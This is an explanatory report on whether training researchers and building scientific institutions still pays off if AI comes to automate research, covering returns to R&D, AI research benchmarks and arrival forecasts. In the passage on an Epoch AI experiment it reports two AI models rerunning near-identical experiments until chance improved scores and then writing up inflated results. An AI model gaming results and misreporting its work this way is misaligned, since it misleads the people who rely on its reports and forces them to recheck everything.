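# Building human research capacity and scientific institutions when AI may automate research

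## What research capacity is and how slowly it pays off

Research capacity is the trained people, fields, institutions, equipment and data that let a society do research. Governments, universities and companies pay for it long before it yields much. A doctoral student in the United States typically trains for five or six years and may then work for more than thirty. Extra public research funding takes about eight years to affect national productivity. An investment's payoff period is the span of years over which it returns its benefits, counted from when the money is spent.

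Research automation, in which AI does research tasks that people did before, gives these long periods new importance. If, within a decade or two, AI can do most research at least as well as human researchers and at lower cost, that change will come before much of today's science funding has fully paid off. Some of that funding might then be wasted, while some might become more valuable. Nearly all the economic evidence on how science pays off comes from decades in which people did the research, so it provides the baseline for judging what AI changes.

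### People, fields, institutions, equipment and data

The best statistics on research capacity are about people. American universities awarded 58,131 research doctorates in 2024, according to *Doctorate Recipients from U.S. Universities*, a yearly census by the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES). The median time to a science or engineering doctorate was 5.6 years from the start of the doctoral programme and 8.0 years from the bachelor's degree. Measured from the bachelor's degree, the median ranged from 6.7 years in the physical sciences to 11.1 in the health sciences, according to NCSES's *Median years to science and engineering research doctorate*. Women who finished in 2022 were on average 31.7 years old and men 31.2, according to WIA Report's *The Gender Gap in the Time It Takes to Earn a Doctoral Degree* (2024). Many graduates then become postdocs, who hold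 temporary research jobs under a senior scientist. Among 2024 graduates with firm plans in the United States, 39 percent were heading for such a post, according to NCSES. Someone who starts a doctorate in autumn 2027 and takes the median time will finish in 2033 and, retiring at 65, would still be working in the mid-2060s.

The National Science Foundation pays $53,000 a year for each of its graduate fellows, with $37,000 going to the student and $16,000 to the university in place of tuition and fees. At that rate, 5.6 years of support costs just under $300,000, excluding laboratory expenses. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, pays close to the same amount per year. Its *Ruth L. Kirschstein National Research Service Award (NRSA) Stipends* (2026) sets a stipend of $29,364, up to $16,000 for tuition and $4,750 for training costs.

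UKRI, Britain's public research funder, spent £465.5 million on 26,595 active doctoral students in 2024–25, or about £17,500 each. The minimum stipend and fee in its *Guidance for training grant holders* came to £24,023 that year; universities, industry and other partners help cover the difference. Turning a promising postdoc into an independent scientist costs much more. UKRI has committed over £885 million to 709 Future Leaders Fellows, or roughly £1.25 million each. The early cohorts are now reaching the end of their seven years of funding.

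A field is a community of researchers who share questions, methods and standards of evidence. Most of its cost is the cost of its people. At NSF's rates, training the 500 doctoral graduates of a modest field costs about $150 million. The growth of doctorates gives a rough idea of how long a field takes to build. Computer and information sciences rose from 2 percent of American doctorates in 2004 to 5 percent in 2024, NCSES reports. Growth took this long even though the subject was established and employers were eager to hire. A new field also needs supervisors before it can train anyone. It can borrow them from neighbouring fields or wait about a decade for its first students to become supervisors.

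Institutions are the universities, institutes and funding agencies that hire researchers, house them and decide whose work to support. The cost of founding one is hard to separate from the cost of running it, because most of the money goes to salaries and buildings for as long as the institution lasts. Even small ones start slowly. Of the 65 Centres for Doctoral Training that won British funding in the 2023 round, only 42 took students in the 2024–25 intake, and UKRI expects some of them to build up their numbers over several years. The benefits have no fixed end date, since a good university outlasts many generations of its staff.

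Research equipment has a price and a planned completion date, though the date can slip. GAO's *Schedule Delays Continue for Some Major and Midscale Research Infrastructure Projects* (2026), an audit for the US Congress, covers seven major NSF projects under construction. Their authorised costs total $2.165 billion, including $571 million for the Vera C. Rubin Observatory, a survey telescope in Chile. Four of the seven had slipped by 4 to 27 months in about a year. The longest delay was to a group of research ships, now due in April 2029. Before construction starts, a major project normally passes through three design phases, each with an outside review. Such a facility mostly produces data, which can outlast the equipment. Rubin's planned survey of the southern sky will run for ten years, and astronomers who never visit Chile will keep using the images afterwards.

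### The doctorate as an exchange

A doctoral student in the sciences is both an apprentice and an employee, who runs experiments, writes code and teaches in return for a stipend, free or cheaper tuition, and training. NCSES's *Research doctorate recipients' primary source of financial support* reports that 42 percent of 2024 graduates in science and engineering were supported mainly by research assistantships or traineeships. The share was 61 percent in engineering and 15 percent in the social sciences. NCSES also reports that 74.5 percent of science and engineering graduates held a research assistantship at some point, and that 85.5 percent of that year's doctorate recipients across all subjects received tuition remission.

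NIH pays a doctoral trainee $29,364 a year and a postdoc in the first year after graduation $63,480. Part of the difference rewards greater skill, but the rest suggests that students accept less than their work is worth because they get something besides money for it.

Researchers learn their skills largely by doing research. For example, a student whose supervisor wants to know how a mutation changes a protein's behaviour may spend months on preparations that fail. By discussing the failures with the supervisor, the student slowly learns which of them point to a bad reagent and which to a bad idea. At the end, the laboratory has its measurement and one more person who could plan the next one. The same grant paid for the measurement and the training, with no breakdown of how much went to each. Data & Society's *Could This Be the Last Generation of Graduate Students?* (2026) describes this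 training as learning to inhabit a field: recognising a good question, picking a method that suits it, and telling when a result needs more work before publication. Recognising a good question is a large part of what scientists call research taste, the judgement of which questions and approaches are worth pursuing.

Some of this is tacit knowledge, meaning skill that nobody can fully write down and that people learn by working beside someone who has it. In the classic laboratory example, the sociologist Harry Collins followed British laboratories in the early 1970s as they tried to copy the TEA laser, a new type of gas laser whose design had been published. None of them got one to work from the published papers alone. The laboratories that succeeded had been in personal contact with people who had built one, though scientists with such contacts sometimes failed too. Contact with a go-between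 who had never built one didn't help.

A society that wants to keep such skill therefore has to keep people practising it near people who are learning it. While research needed student labour, this happened without anyone budgeting for it. If an AI system takes over the student's task, it can still produce the measurement, but the work no longer trains a new researcher. Economists have begun to study this problem with models of apprenticeship.

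### How long research takes to pay, and how much

The simplest estimate of what research is worth to a whole economy comes from Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*. Earlier work had often added up the costs and benefits of particular inventions, which risks picking winners. They compare everything a country spends on research, dead ends included, with all the growth in income per person. The ratio of benefit to cost is

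ρ = (g / r) ÷ (x / y)

where g is the yearly growth of income per person, r the discount rate (how much less a benefit counts for each year one has to wait for it) and x / y the share of national income that goes to research and development (R&D). For the United States they take g as 1.8 percent, r as 5 percent and x / y as 2.7 percent. One year's research then raises income by 1.8 percent for good. A permanent gain of that size is worth 36 percent of a year's income today, against a cost of 2.7 percent, so a dollar of R&D brings $13.30 of benefits.

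That figure assumes the benefits start immediately. To allow for a delay of D years, Jones and Summers multiply the ratio by e^(−(r − g)D). They subtract g because a later, richer economy gains more from the same percentage improvement. They set r − g at 5 percent, which is higher than the 3.2 percent their baseline implies, so the delayed ratios are conservative.

| Years before benefits start | Benefit per $1 of R&D | Yearly rate of return |
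|---|---|---|
| 0 | $13.30 | 67% |
| 6.5 | $9.60 | 20% |
| 10 | $8.10 | 16% |
| 20 | $4.90 | 11% |

The 6.5-year row is the middle estimate for all American R&D. Product development makes up 63 percent of that R&D and has a lag of about three years. Basic research, which is done with no application in view, makes up 17 percent and has an estimated lag of about 20 years. Since universities do much of the basic research and nearly all of the doctoral training, the bottom row is probably the better guide to spending on research capacity.

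The method's weak point is that it credits research with all growth in income per person. If new ideas raise income only after firms buy new machines to use them, and those machines are also counted as a cost, the benefit-cost ratio with no delay falls from 13.3 to between 4.0 and 5.3. Other omissions make the estimate too low, because national income largely misses the value of longer and healthier lives and leaves out foreigners' gains. The result is also an average over all research, so the return on the next dollar may be different.

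Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, come closer to measuring the return on an additional dollar by studying what happened after American research budgets changed. They used budget documents, committee reports and newspapers to establish why Congress made each of 257 large changes in research funding at five federal agencies between 1947 and 2019. They set aside 46 that responded to short-run economic conditions, such as recessions or energy shocks, because those conditions might have affected productivity themselves. They then tracked the economy for 15 years after the remaining changes, controlling for earlier trends in productivity, private R&D and share prices.

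Productivity did not visibly change for several years after an increase in non-defence research money. The number of working researchers rose from about the third year, valuable patents from the seventh, and new doctorates in science and engineering from the seventh or eighth. Total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital, was clearly higher between years 8 and 15. An increase large enough to raise the government's accumulated stock of R&D by 1 percent eventually raised business productivity by about 0.2 percent. From this, Fieldhouse and Mertens derive returns of 140 to 210 percent, meaning that each dollar added to the non-defence stock raised output by $1.40 to $2.10 a year before depreciation. Defence research showed no such long-run gain within 15 years, perhaps because so much of it is secret.

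The exact size of these returns is uncertain, because 74 years of one country's history contain only about five separate 15-year periods. When Fieldhouse and Mertens leave out NASA, whose budget swung most, the estimated effect stays the same size but becomes much less certain. A study by the economist Arnaud Dyèvre, which Clancy discusses in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth*, supports the direction of the effect. It uses the records of individual firms and attributes about a third of the postwar slowdown in American productivity growth to falling government R&D.

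Much of the value in calculations of this kind lies far in the future. At a discount rate of 5 percent, half the value of a permanent gain arrives more than 14 years after the gain begins. Jones and Summers treat the gain as permanent even when a later invention replaces the first one, because the later invention starts from a higher level. In one of their thought experiments, a country that skips a single year of research and then resumes reaches every later level of income one year late. This holds only if research resumes at its old speed. If AI made research much faster, the country could catch up, and the benefit of having done the work earlier would last only until then.

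### Who receives the return

All of these are social returns, which count benefits to everyone. A student's private return is later pay and enjoyment of the work, minus the earnings given up during training. Social and private returns can differ greatly. Jones and Summers mention the Human Genome Project, electricity and the computer as cases where the originators' gains may have been small compared with everyone else's. A private investor could not earn the 67 percent annual return, because most of the benefit goes to people who never paid for the research. This is the usual argument for spending public money on science and scientists.

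The costs of a doctorate are also shared unevenly. According to NCSES, only 11 percent of people who earned science and engineering doctorates in 2024 paid for them mainly from their own resources, compared with 47 percent in education. In the sciences, then, the public and universities provide most of the money, and students contribute years of their time.

AI could move the private and social returns in opposite directions. If it did most of the work that employers now hire scientists for, the pay premium for a doctorate might shrink even as discoveries became more plentiful. Society might still badly need some people who can tell whether those discoveries are right, but no employer would have to pay them what their judgment is worth to society. Because students decide based on the private return, they would stay away if it fell, even if society still needed them.

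## How much research AI does now and when it might do most of it

Research automation comes in degrees, and one field can be at several of them at once.

| Degree | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Assistance | Helps with part of a task, such as finding papers or explaining an error | The rest of the task |
| Whole tasks | Completes one task, such as writing an analysis program | Plan the project, hand out tasks and check the results |
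| Supervised projects | Plans a project, carries it out and writes it up | Set the question, review the work at a few points, and accept or reject it |
| Independent research | Chooses questions and finishes projects alone | Pay for the research and use it |

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has made a finer scale that covers only AI research. It divides that research into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 for how far AI automates it.

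The range of research an AI can do matters as well as how independently it works. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes a robot called Adam that, in the 2000s, was already forming hypotheses about yeast genes, choosing experiments to decide between them and running those experiments itself, but could do nothing else. The arrival date is when AI can do most research at least as well as human researchers, at lower cost. It could come before AI does research independently, because AI that ran most projects well and cheaply under light supervision would meet this definition even if people still chose the questions.

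### Mathematics and theoretical computer science

AI has gone furthest in mathematics. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous claim about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. In July Anthropic's Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when certain algebraic maps can be reversed. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports both results and says that leading models struggled with arithmetic three years earlier.

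Larger results followed in the autumn. In September, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 copies of an unreleased model, working together for 88 hours, had solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem by proving that the equations of fluid flow can break down when a smooth outside force pushes the fluid. In October, OpenAI released 722 papers on hundreds of problems, according to Hindustan Times' *As AI cracks hard Math, how will my son’s generation thrive?*; by the middle of the month it had withdrawn three and revised 14. That month, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, one of the main assumptions of theoretical computer science, which held that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponentially long to solve. Anthropic reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI,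 came in November.

Announcements like these leave out the problems that AI tried and failed to solve. The First Proof project gives a fairer sample, since mathematicians pick the problems in advance from their own unpublished research. For the first round, *First Proof* (2026) posed ten questions with encrypted answers and invited anyone to try them before the answers were released on 13 February. OpenAI believed that at least five of its attempts were correct, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* (2026). In June the organisers ran the tests themselves, and *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid and Srivastava, 2026) published the solutions and referee reports. The best system solved six of the ten problems according to *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026), and six or seven according to Scientific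 American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. By October the top score was nine. AI therefore went from solving about half the problems to nearly all of them in eight months, though the trend is imprecise because the problems changed each time and the February round was informal.

People wrote the questions in First Proof, and proving a given statement is only one task in a mathematical project, though often the largest. Yu Deng, who won a Fields Medal in July, told Understanding AI that mathematicians will continue to supply new theories and frameworks while AI fills in technical details. Jacob Tsimerman, who won the same prize and then joined OpenAI's safety team, expects AI to surpass what professional mathematicians do now "very shortly". Tsimerman points out that people once said AI would never do mathematics, and later said it would solve contest problems but never do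 research. That record is a good reason to distrust claims about what AI will never do, but it helps less in predicting when AI will take the next step.

### Data analysis

A typical measurement at a particle collider takes years and can fill most of a doctorate. In *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics*, Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a short description of the physics goal and archived data from detectors at CERN. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, planned the analysis, chose which collisions to keep, estimated how many unrelated events would mimic the signal, worked out the uncertainties, ran the statistics and drafted a paper. Other agents reviewed each stage. When experts read the reports quickly, they usually passed for the work of a junior graduate student. One report contained the first measurement of the Lund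 plane using data from the old LEP collider. The Lund plane is a map of how a jet of particles radiates as it spreads.

The physicists still set each goal and wrote down the field's methods and conventions, much as a supervisor would explain them to a student. They kept one checkpoint during the analysis, at unblinding, when analysts who have fixed their method on simulations first look at the real data. Afterwards they examined two of the results more closely and offered the rest only as a demonstration of the system. Moreno and colleagues expect people to stay heavily involved in analyses that need new techniques.

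This is a real but supervised research project in a field with unusually explicit rules for a good analysis, and people had built the detectors and collected the data long before. Results elsewhere are more mixed. Hindustan Times reports two cases from Harvard astronomers. Alyssa Goodman had spent years on the problem of separating the motion of a galaxy's spiral arms from other effects, and ChatGPT did it in minutes. Cecilia Garraffo asked Claude for help with a spinning black hole and got an impressive-looking paper that repackaged old ideas.

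### Long tasks and open questions

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete 50% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks and found that horizons double about every 3.6 months. If that pace held, in autumn 2028 the horizon would pass a working year of 2,000 hours, and in mid-2029 it would pass the 5.6 years of a median American science doctorate.

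There are good reasons not to treat those dates as predictions of when research will be automated. The 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers, and companies can train AI by trial and error on such tasks far more easily than on choosing a research direction. METR also tested models on tasks that depend on judgement. Its staff found none of the models' designs for new tests of AI useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

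Horizons also look much shorter in everyday work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports OpenAI's estimate that in October its agents finished 46 percent of its researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks without help, and 35 percent of the four-to-eight-hour ones. That implies a horizon of roughly three hours, a ninth of METR's figure. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such data to argue that forecasts built on benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do, and that the gap is widening. The objection is a strong one, but the same data show fast progress. In March the agents finished only 23 percent of the two-to-four-hour tasks, so by October they were doing better on tasks twice as long. The mix of tasks may also have changed, since researchers tend to hand over harder work as models improve.

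Two experiments in 2026 tested more directly whether AI can carry out whole research projects. In one, published by Epoch AI in October as *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a method for the later stages of training a language model. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Owen and Bye compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention that neither model had seen. In that method, a model learns from its own mistakes.

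Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15 percent once Owen and Bye allowed for its slower training. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced better scores, then wrote up inflated results, so people had to check everything. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that had apparently memorised the human paper, scored higher but still fell short of the human method, which suggests that carrying out a good idea is hard for AI too. The comparison is demanding, though, because it sets a few AI attempts against a single published success, and most human attempts to invent a training method presumably fail as well.

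In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research questions without a numerical target. They took the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to a leading AI conference but not yet made public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data no longer resembles what a model learned from. They gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 to run the model, extra money for experiments and full web access. The human authors then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would, on a scale from 1 to 6. They gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

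The agents handled the engineering well. They fixed broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments without help, although nine of eleven collaborators polled beforehand had expected them to get stuck in endless errors. Their first hypotheses also resembled those of the human authors, but the agents lacked the judgement to pursue them. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours because of tests too small to be conclusive, and ended with more than half of their model budget unspent. When automated reviewers rejected the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the work.

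The exact scores mean little because there were only two questions and the graders knew that AI had written the papers. The pattern of failure is more informative, because a rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced nearly all of it. People supplied the question in both experiments, so neither tested independent research.

Stronger models have come out since, but they still have trouble with ordinary professional work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on Epoch AI's own tasks, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

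When AI might do most research also depends on when it becomes cheaper than people, and there is little evidence on that. METR compared costs on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Human contributors spend about $2,500 worth of time on each 1 percent gain in speed. The best of six AI models was better value than people only up to a budget of about $3,300, and the weakest never was, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. At OpenAI, the median researcher's agents used about $2,400 worth of computing a day in October.

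### Is AI speeding up its own development?

If AI makes AI research much faster, forecasts that extrapolate from past progress will give dates that are too late. METR investigated this inside Anthropic for 11 weeks and found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. METR's best guess is that about 80 percent of the speed-up comes from AI helping with the research. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* notes that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure, so outsiders can't check much of it. Human researchers still direct the work and use AI mostly as an assistant.

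METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that makes a gain of this kind plausible for at least one sort of work. People had eight hours to make a training program run faster, using either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight.

Google DeepMind has given mixed accounts of how much AI speeds up its work. In October it reported no significant speed-up, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reports that the lab's internal index of model ability had risen at a steady rate and that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The lab attributed Gemini 4 Argon's unusually high score to more computing power and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray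 Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in recent gains. The October statement deserves more weight because it rested on measurements, though it may already be out of date.

OpenAI's staff still credit people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). One of them claimed to be better than AI at judging which ideas deserve attention, but was not at all sure how long that would last.

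### What the forecasts date

Published dates for research automation run from 2027 to 2050, partly because they refer to different events.

At the early end of the forecasts, Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says a naive extrapolation from METR's findings at Anthropic implies less than a year until AI can fully improve itself. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away or more, and progress in mathematics was a major reason he changed his view. In a debate Patel published two weeks after that piece, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion produces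 AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040.

| Source | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Mowshowitz | Within a year of November 2026 | AI fully improves itself |
| OpenAI (a goal) | March 2028 | An AI researcher can advance deep learning and alignment |
| Patel | About 2028 | AI matches the best human AI researchers |
| Erdil | 20% chance before 2029 | An intelligence explosion yields AI better than any human expert |
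| Patel | 2030 | AI matches the best experts in every field |
| METR (a simple model) | About 2032 | AI automates 99% of AI research and development |
| Erdil | 2040 (median) | Full automation |
| King (a goal) | 2050 | AI automates Nobel-quality discoveries |

None of these is exactly an arrival date. Patel's 2030 comes closest, but it is for matching the best experts, which is a higher bar than matching researchers in general, and the forecast doesn't specify the cost. Erdil's median is for full automation, which requires more than doing most of the work, so it is compatible with an arrival date well before 2040. A doctoral student who starts in autumn 2027 and finishes in 2033 will graduate three years after Patel's date for every field and seven years before Erdil's median.

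Even experts' short-range forecasts have shifted within months. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the best time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) called the guess much too conservative. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to the January guess, although it is based on harder tasks.

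Most of the nearer dates concern AI research itself, which is unusually easy to automate. Its experiments are computer programs that finish in hours or days, often produce a score automatically, and can run in thousands of copies at once. These features also help companies train AI to do the experiments better. A biologist studying a mutation has to wait for cells to grow and relies on a tacit understanding of experiments. King lists this understanding and physical grounding among the things human scientists still do better than AI.

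Automated AI research could shorten the wait by producing AI that is much better at biology. Patel's two dates roughly imply this, with about two years between AI research and everything else. The gap also depends on robots. Anthropic says that speeding up laboratory research depends on AI being able to act in the physical world, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Its latest model beat other leading general-purpose models at controlling a simulated two-armed robot, but that is still some way from running a cell culture. Biology that consists of analysing existing data may therefore be automated at about the same time as AI research, and bench work some years later, because even an expert AI would have to wait for experiments to finish.

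## The argument that long investments in research capacity are wasted

Some people who build AI now advise against long scientific training. Fortune reports that Jad Tarifi, who founded Google's first generative-AI team, predicts that even applying AI to robotics will be a solved problem by the time a new student finishes a PhD. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2025), a researcher at Anthropic, made the case at more length in *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days of the Anthropocene*, a talk to young scientists. Sohl-Dickstein warned that a scientist might work very hard for two years on a project that AI could do in three days by the end of that time. The talk also described a student who expected human-level AI in about three years, yet planned to finish a doctorate, take a postdoc and then look for a faculty job. Sohl-Dickstein concluded that people who believe such a forecast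 should plan their lives by it.

Applied to research capacity as a whole, the argument has four premises:

1. Research capacity returns most of its benefits many years after society pays for it.
2. AI will do most research at least as well as people, at lower cost, before then.
3. Trained people and their institutions will be worth little after that.
4. The money has better uses now.

Spending on training researchers returns little if the benefits take years to arrive, AI automates research before then, and the researchers' skills lose their value as a result. Whether the money is wasted also depends on how else it could be spent, because even a poor return may be better than the alternatives. Other spending can also be the better choice when AI doesn't reduce the benefits of training at all.

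### Late benefits and early AI

Students produce research while they train, although most of the benefits of training do come later. In *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*, Lawsen (2023), a careers adviser at the charity 80,000 Hours, argues that a doctorate is closer to an entry-level research job than to a delay in starting a career. Students in American programmes, however, may spend the first year or two largely in classes. A funder who pays a stipend in 2027 will probably get some research by 2030, even if AI can automate research by 2035.

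Research funding also pays for more than findings. Flanagan, writing for the OECD, notes that governments have long funded science to secure a supply of skilled researchers, a key aim when Britain created its Department of Scientific and Industrial Research in 1916. The mathematician David Bessis argues in *Letter to a PhD student* that universities expanded mainly to teach undergraduates, with much academic research as a by-product. If he is right, universities would still have much of their reason to employ professors after research was automated, at least until AI took over teaching too.

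Forecasts for when AI will do most research differ by decades. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) called it "fairly likely" that AI would match the best human researchers within the coming years, and progress since then has made early dates easier to believe. Acting on a confident forecast can still be a mistake. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, advised hospitals to stop training radiologists, saying it was obvious that AI would do better within five years. Ten years later, Bessis notes, the United States is short of radiologists.

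Bessis argues that Hinton's prediction failed because radiologists had always done more than spot tumours on scans. If so, Hinton's main error was misjudging how valuable radiologists would be once AI could read scans, and a better forecast of the technology would not have corrected it. A single failed prediction proves little, and mathematicians who said AI would never do research were wrong in the opposite direction. But the radiologists' case shows why the date of automation and the value of people afterwards need separate estimates.

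### What trained people are worth afterwards

Residual value is the share of an investment's yearly benefit that remains after the arrival date. The waste argument holds only if residual value is close to zero.

The economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) gives this argument some support in *We Won't be Missed*, a model of an economy in which computing power can do all economically valuable work. Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which growth requires, from supplementary work, which it does not. As computing power expands, the economy automates all the bottleneck work and may leave some supplementary work to people. Wages approach the cost of the computing needed to reproduce a person's work, and labour's share of national income approaches zero. According to Fortune (2026), Restrepo lists reducing existential risks among the bottlenecks, while much of today's other work may never be important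 enough to automate. Research looks like bottleneck work, so a scientist's skills might lose their special value sooner than those of many people with less training.

A wage tied to the cost of computing can still be high if reproducing the worker's skill takes a great deal of computing. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) drops the assumption that all kinds of task take the same amount of computing to automate. If physical tasks need far more computing than mental ones, people can go on doing them for a long time, and indefinitely if the supply of computing is limited. An experimental biologist's skill at the bench might then keep its value longer than a theorist's skill at proofs. How much longer depends on progress in robotics, which could be fast once AI designs the robots.

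*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that pay for work whose results are easy to measure falls towards the cost of computing, however skilled the work is, while pay for work that is hard to measure rises with the productivity of the whole economy. A scientist with good research taste could therefore have a residual value above 1. This premium is insecure, because a way to measure research taste would also make it possible to automate.

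Residual value may also change over time. Sohl-Dickstein expects AI to let the best few percent of people in each occupation do so much more that they will be in extreme demand for a while, before demand for them drops to almost nothing.

These are all predictions about pay, which is the private return to training. The social return can stay high after salaries fall, and it is what matters when a government decides whether to fund training.

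### A worked example

A doctorate that begins today yields a benefit *b* every year from year 5, when the student finishes, to year 40, when the scientist retires. The example ignores research done during training. It discounts future benefits at 3 percent a year, the rate that Freeman and Groom (2026) recommend for the first 30 years of British public projects in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report for the Treasury. If AI never arrives, the present value is

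V₀ = b × (e^(−0.03 × 5) − e^(−0.03 × 40)) ÷ 0.03 = 18.65b

Now suppose AI arrives at an unknown time, with the same hazard *h* each year. The hazard is the rate at which arrival happens among the futures where it has not happened yet. The chance that AI has still not arrived by year *t* is e^(−ht). Before arrival the doctorate yields *b* a year, and afterwards it yields *rb*, where *r* is the residual value (and not the discount rate, as in Jones and Summers's formula). The expected benefit in year *t* is therefore

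b × [e^(−ht) + r(1 − e^(−ht))] = b × [r + (1 − r)e^(−ht)]

Discounting this and adding up the years from 5 to 40 gives

V = rV₀ + (1 − r)Vₕ

where Vₕ is the value of the benefits that come before arrival:

Vₕ = b × (e^(−5(0.03 + h)) − e^(−40(0.03 + h))) ÷ (0.03 + h)

With a hazard of 0.07, the chance of arrival reaches 50% after 9.9 years, in late 2036. With a hazard of 0.20, it reaches 50% after 3.5 years, in mid-2030, which is close to Patel's date for AI that matches the best experts in every field.

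| Residual value (r) | Present value at h = 0.07 | Present value at h = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.88b (32% of the value without AI) | 1.38b (7%) |
| 0.3 | 9.71b (52%) | 6.56b (35%) |
| 1 | 18.65b (100%) | 18.65b (100%) |
| 1.5 | 25.03b (134%) | 27.29b (146%) |

Even in the top row, the doctorate may be worth its cost. If it keeps 32 percent of its value, it breaks even if its benefits without AI would have been at least 3.2 times its cost. If it keeps 7 percent, those benefits would have to be about 13.5 times its cost. Many good investments would return 3.2 times their cost, but few would return 13.5 times.

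Residual value can matter more than the date. When *r* is 0, moving the even-chance date from ten years away to three and a half cuts the doctorate's worth from 32 percent to 7. Raising *r* from 0 to 0.26 is enough to cancel that loss. The date matters less as *r* approaches 1, because the hazard affects only Vₕ, which has a weight of 1 − *r*. When *r* is above 1, earlier arrival makes the doctorate more valuable, because the scientist spends more of a career working with AI that multiplies the value of the work. Knowing whether someone expects AI to do most research by 2030 or by 2037 is therefore not always enough to predict whether they would fund a doctorate.

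The example can also include Sohl-Dickstein's boom and bust. If arrival raises the yearly benefit to 1.5*b* for five years and the benefit then drops to zero, the doctorate keeps 51 percent of its value at the lower hazard and 26 percent at the higher one. The short boom therefore makes up a good part of the loss.

Assuming a constant hazard is a simplification, because it implies that if AI hadn't arrived by 2040, people would then expect to wait as long as they do today. Most forecasters think some years are much more likely than others. But the assumption does account for how uncertainty about the date raises the doctorate's expected value. If AI were certain to arrive after 9.9 years and *r* were 0, the doctorate would keep 21 percent of its value instead of 32 percent. If AI were certain to arrive after 3.5 years, the doctorate would keep nothing, because the student would still be in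 training.

With *r* at 0, the hazard has the same effect as raising the discount rate to 10 percent in one case and 23 percent in the other. British officials discount at 3.5 percent, according to *HM Treasury's Discounting* (2026), and that rate includes one percentage point for catastrophic risk, far less than the hazards in the example. Freeman and Groom recommend including the risk of obsolescence in the estimate of benefits, as the example does, rather than in the discount rate. The choice matters here because a higher discount rate can only reduce the value of later benefits, so it cannot represent AI that makes a scientist more useful.

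Similar arithmetic gives a rough test of research spending as a whole. Suppose the benefits of research ended once AI could automate it, and the chance of that happening was 7 percent a year. Jones and Summers's estimate of $9.60 in benefits per dollar of American R&D would then fall to about $2.50. The $4.90 estimate for research with a 20-year lag, which is typical of basic research, would fall to about $0.50, less than the money spent. The assumption is harsh, because it means that AI would quickly have made the same discoveries anyway. But the result shows that the waste argument is much stronger for basic research than for research that pays off within a few years.

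### Undercut or outweighed

An investment is undercut if AI destroys its benefits, and outweighed if its benefits survive but something else is worth more. Hayley Clatterbuck and colleagues at Rethink Priorities, a research group that compares ways of doing good, examined the claim that AI undercuts investments in charitable causes such as global health and animal welfare.

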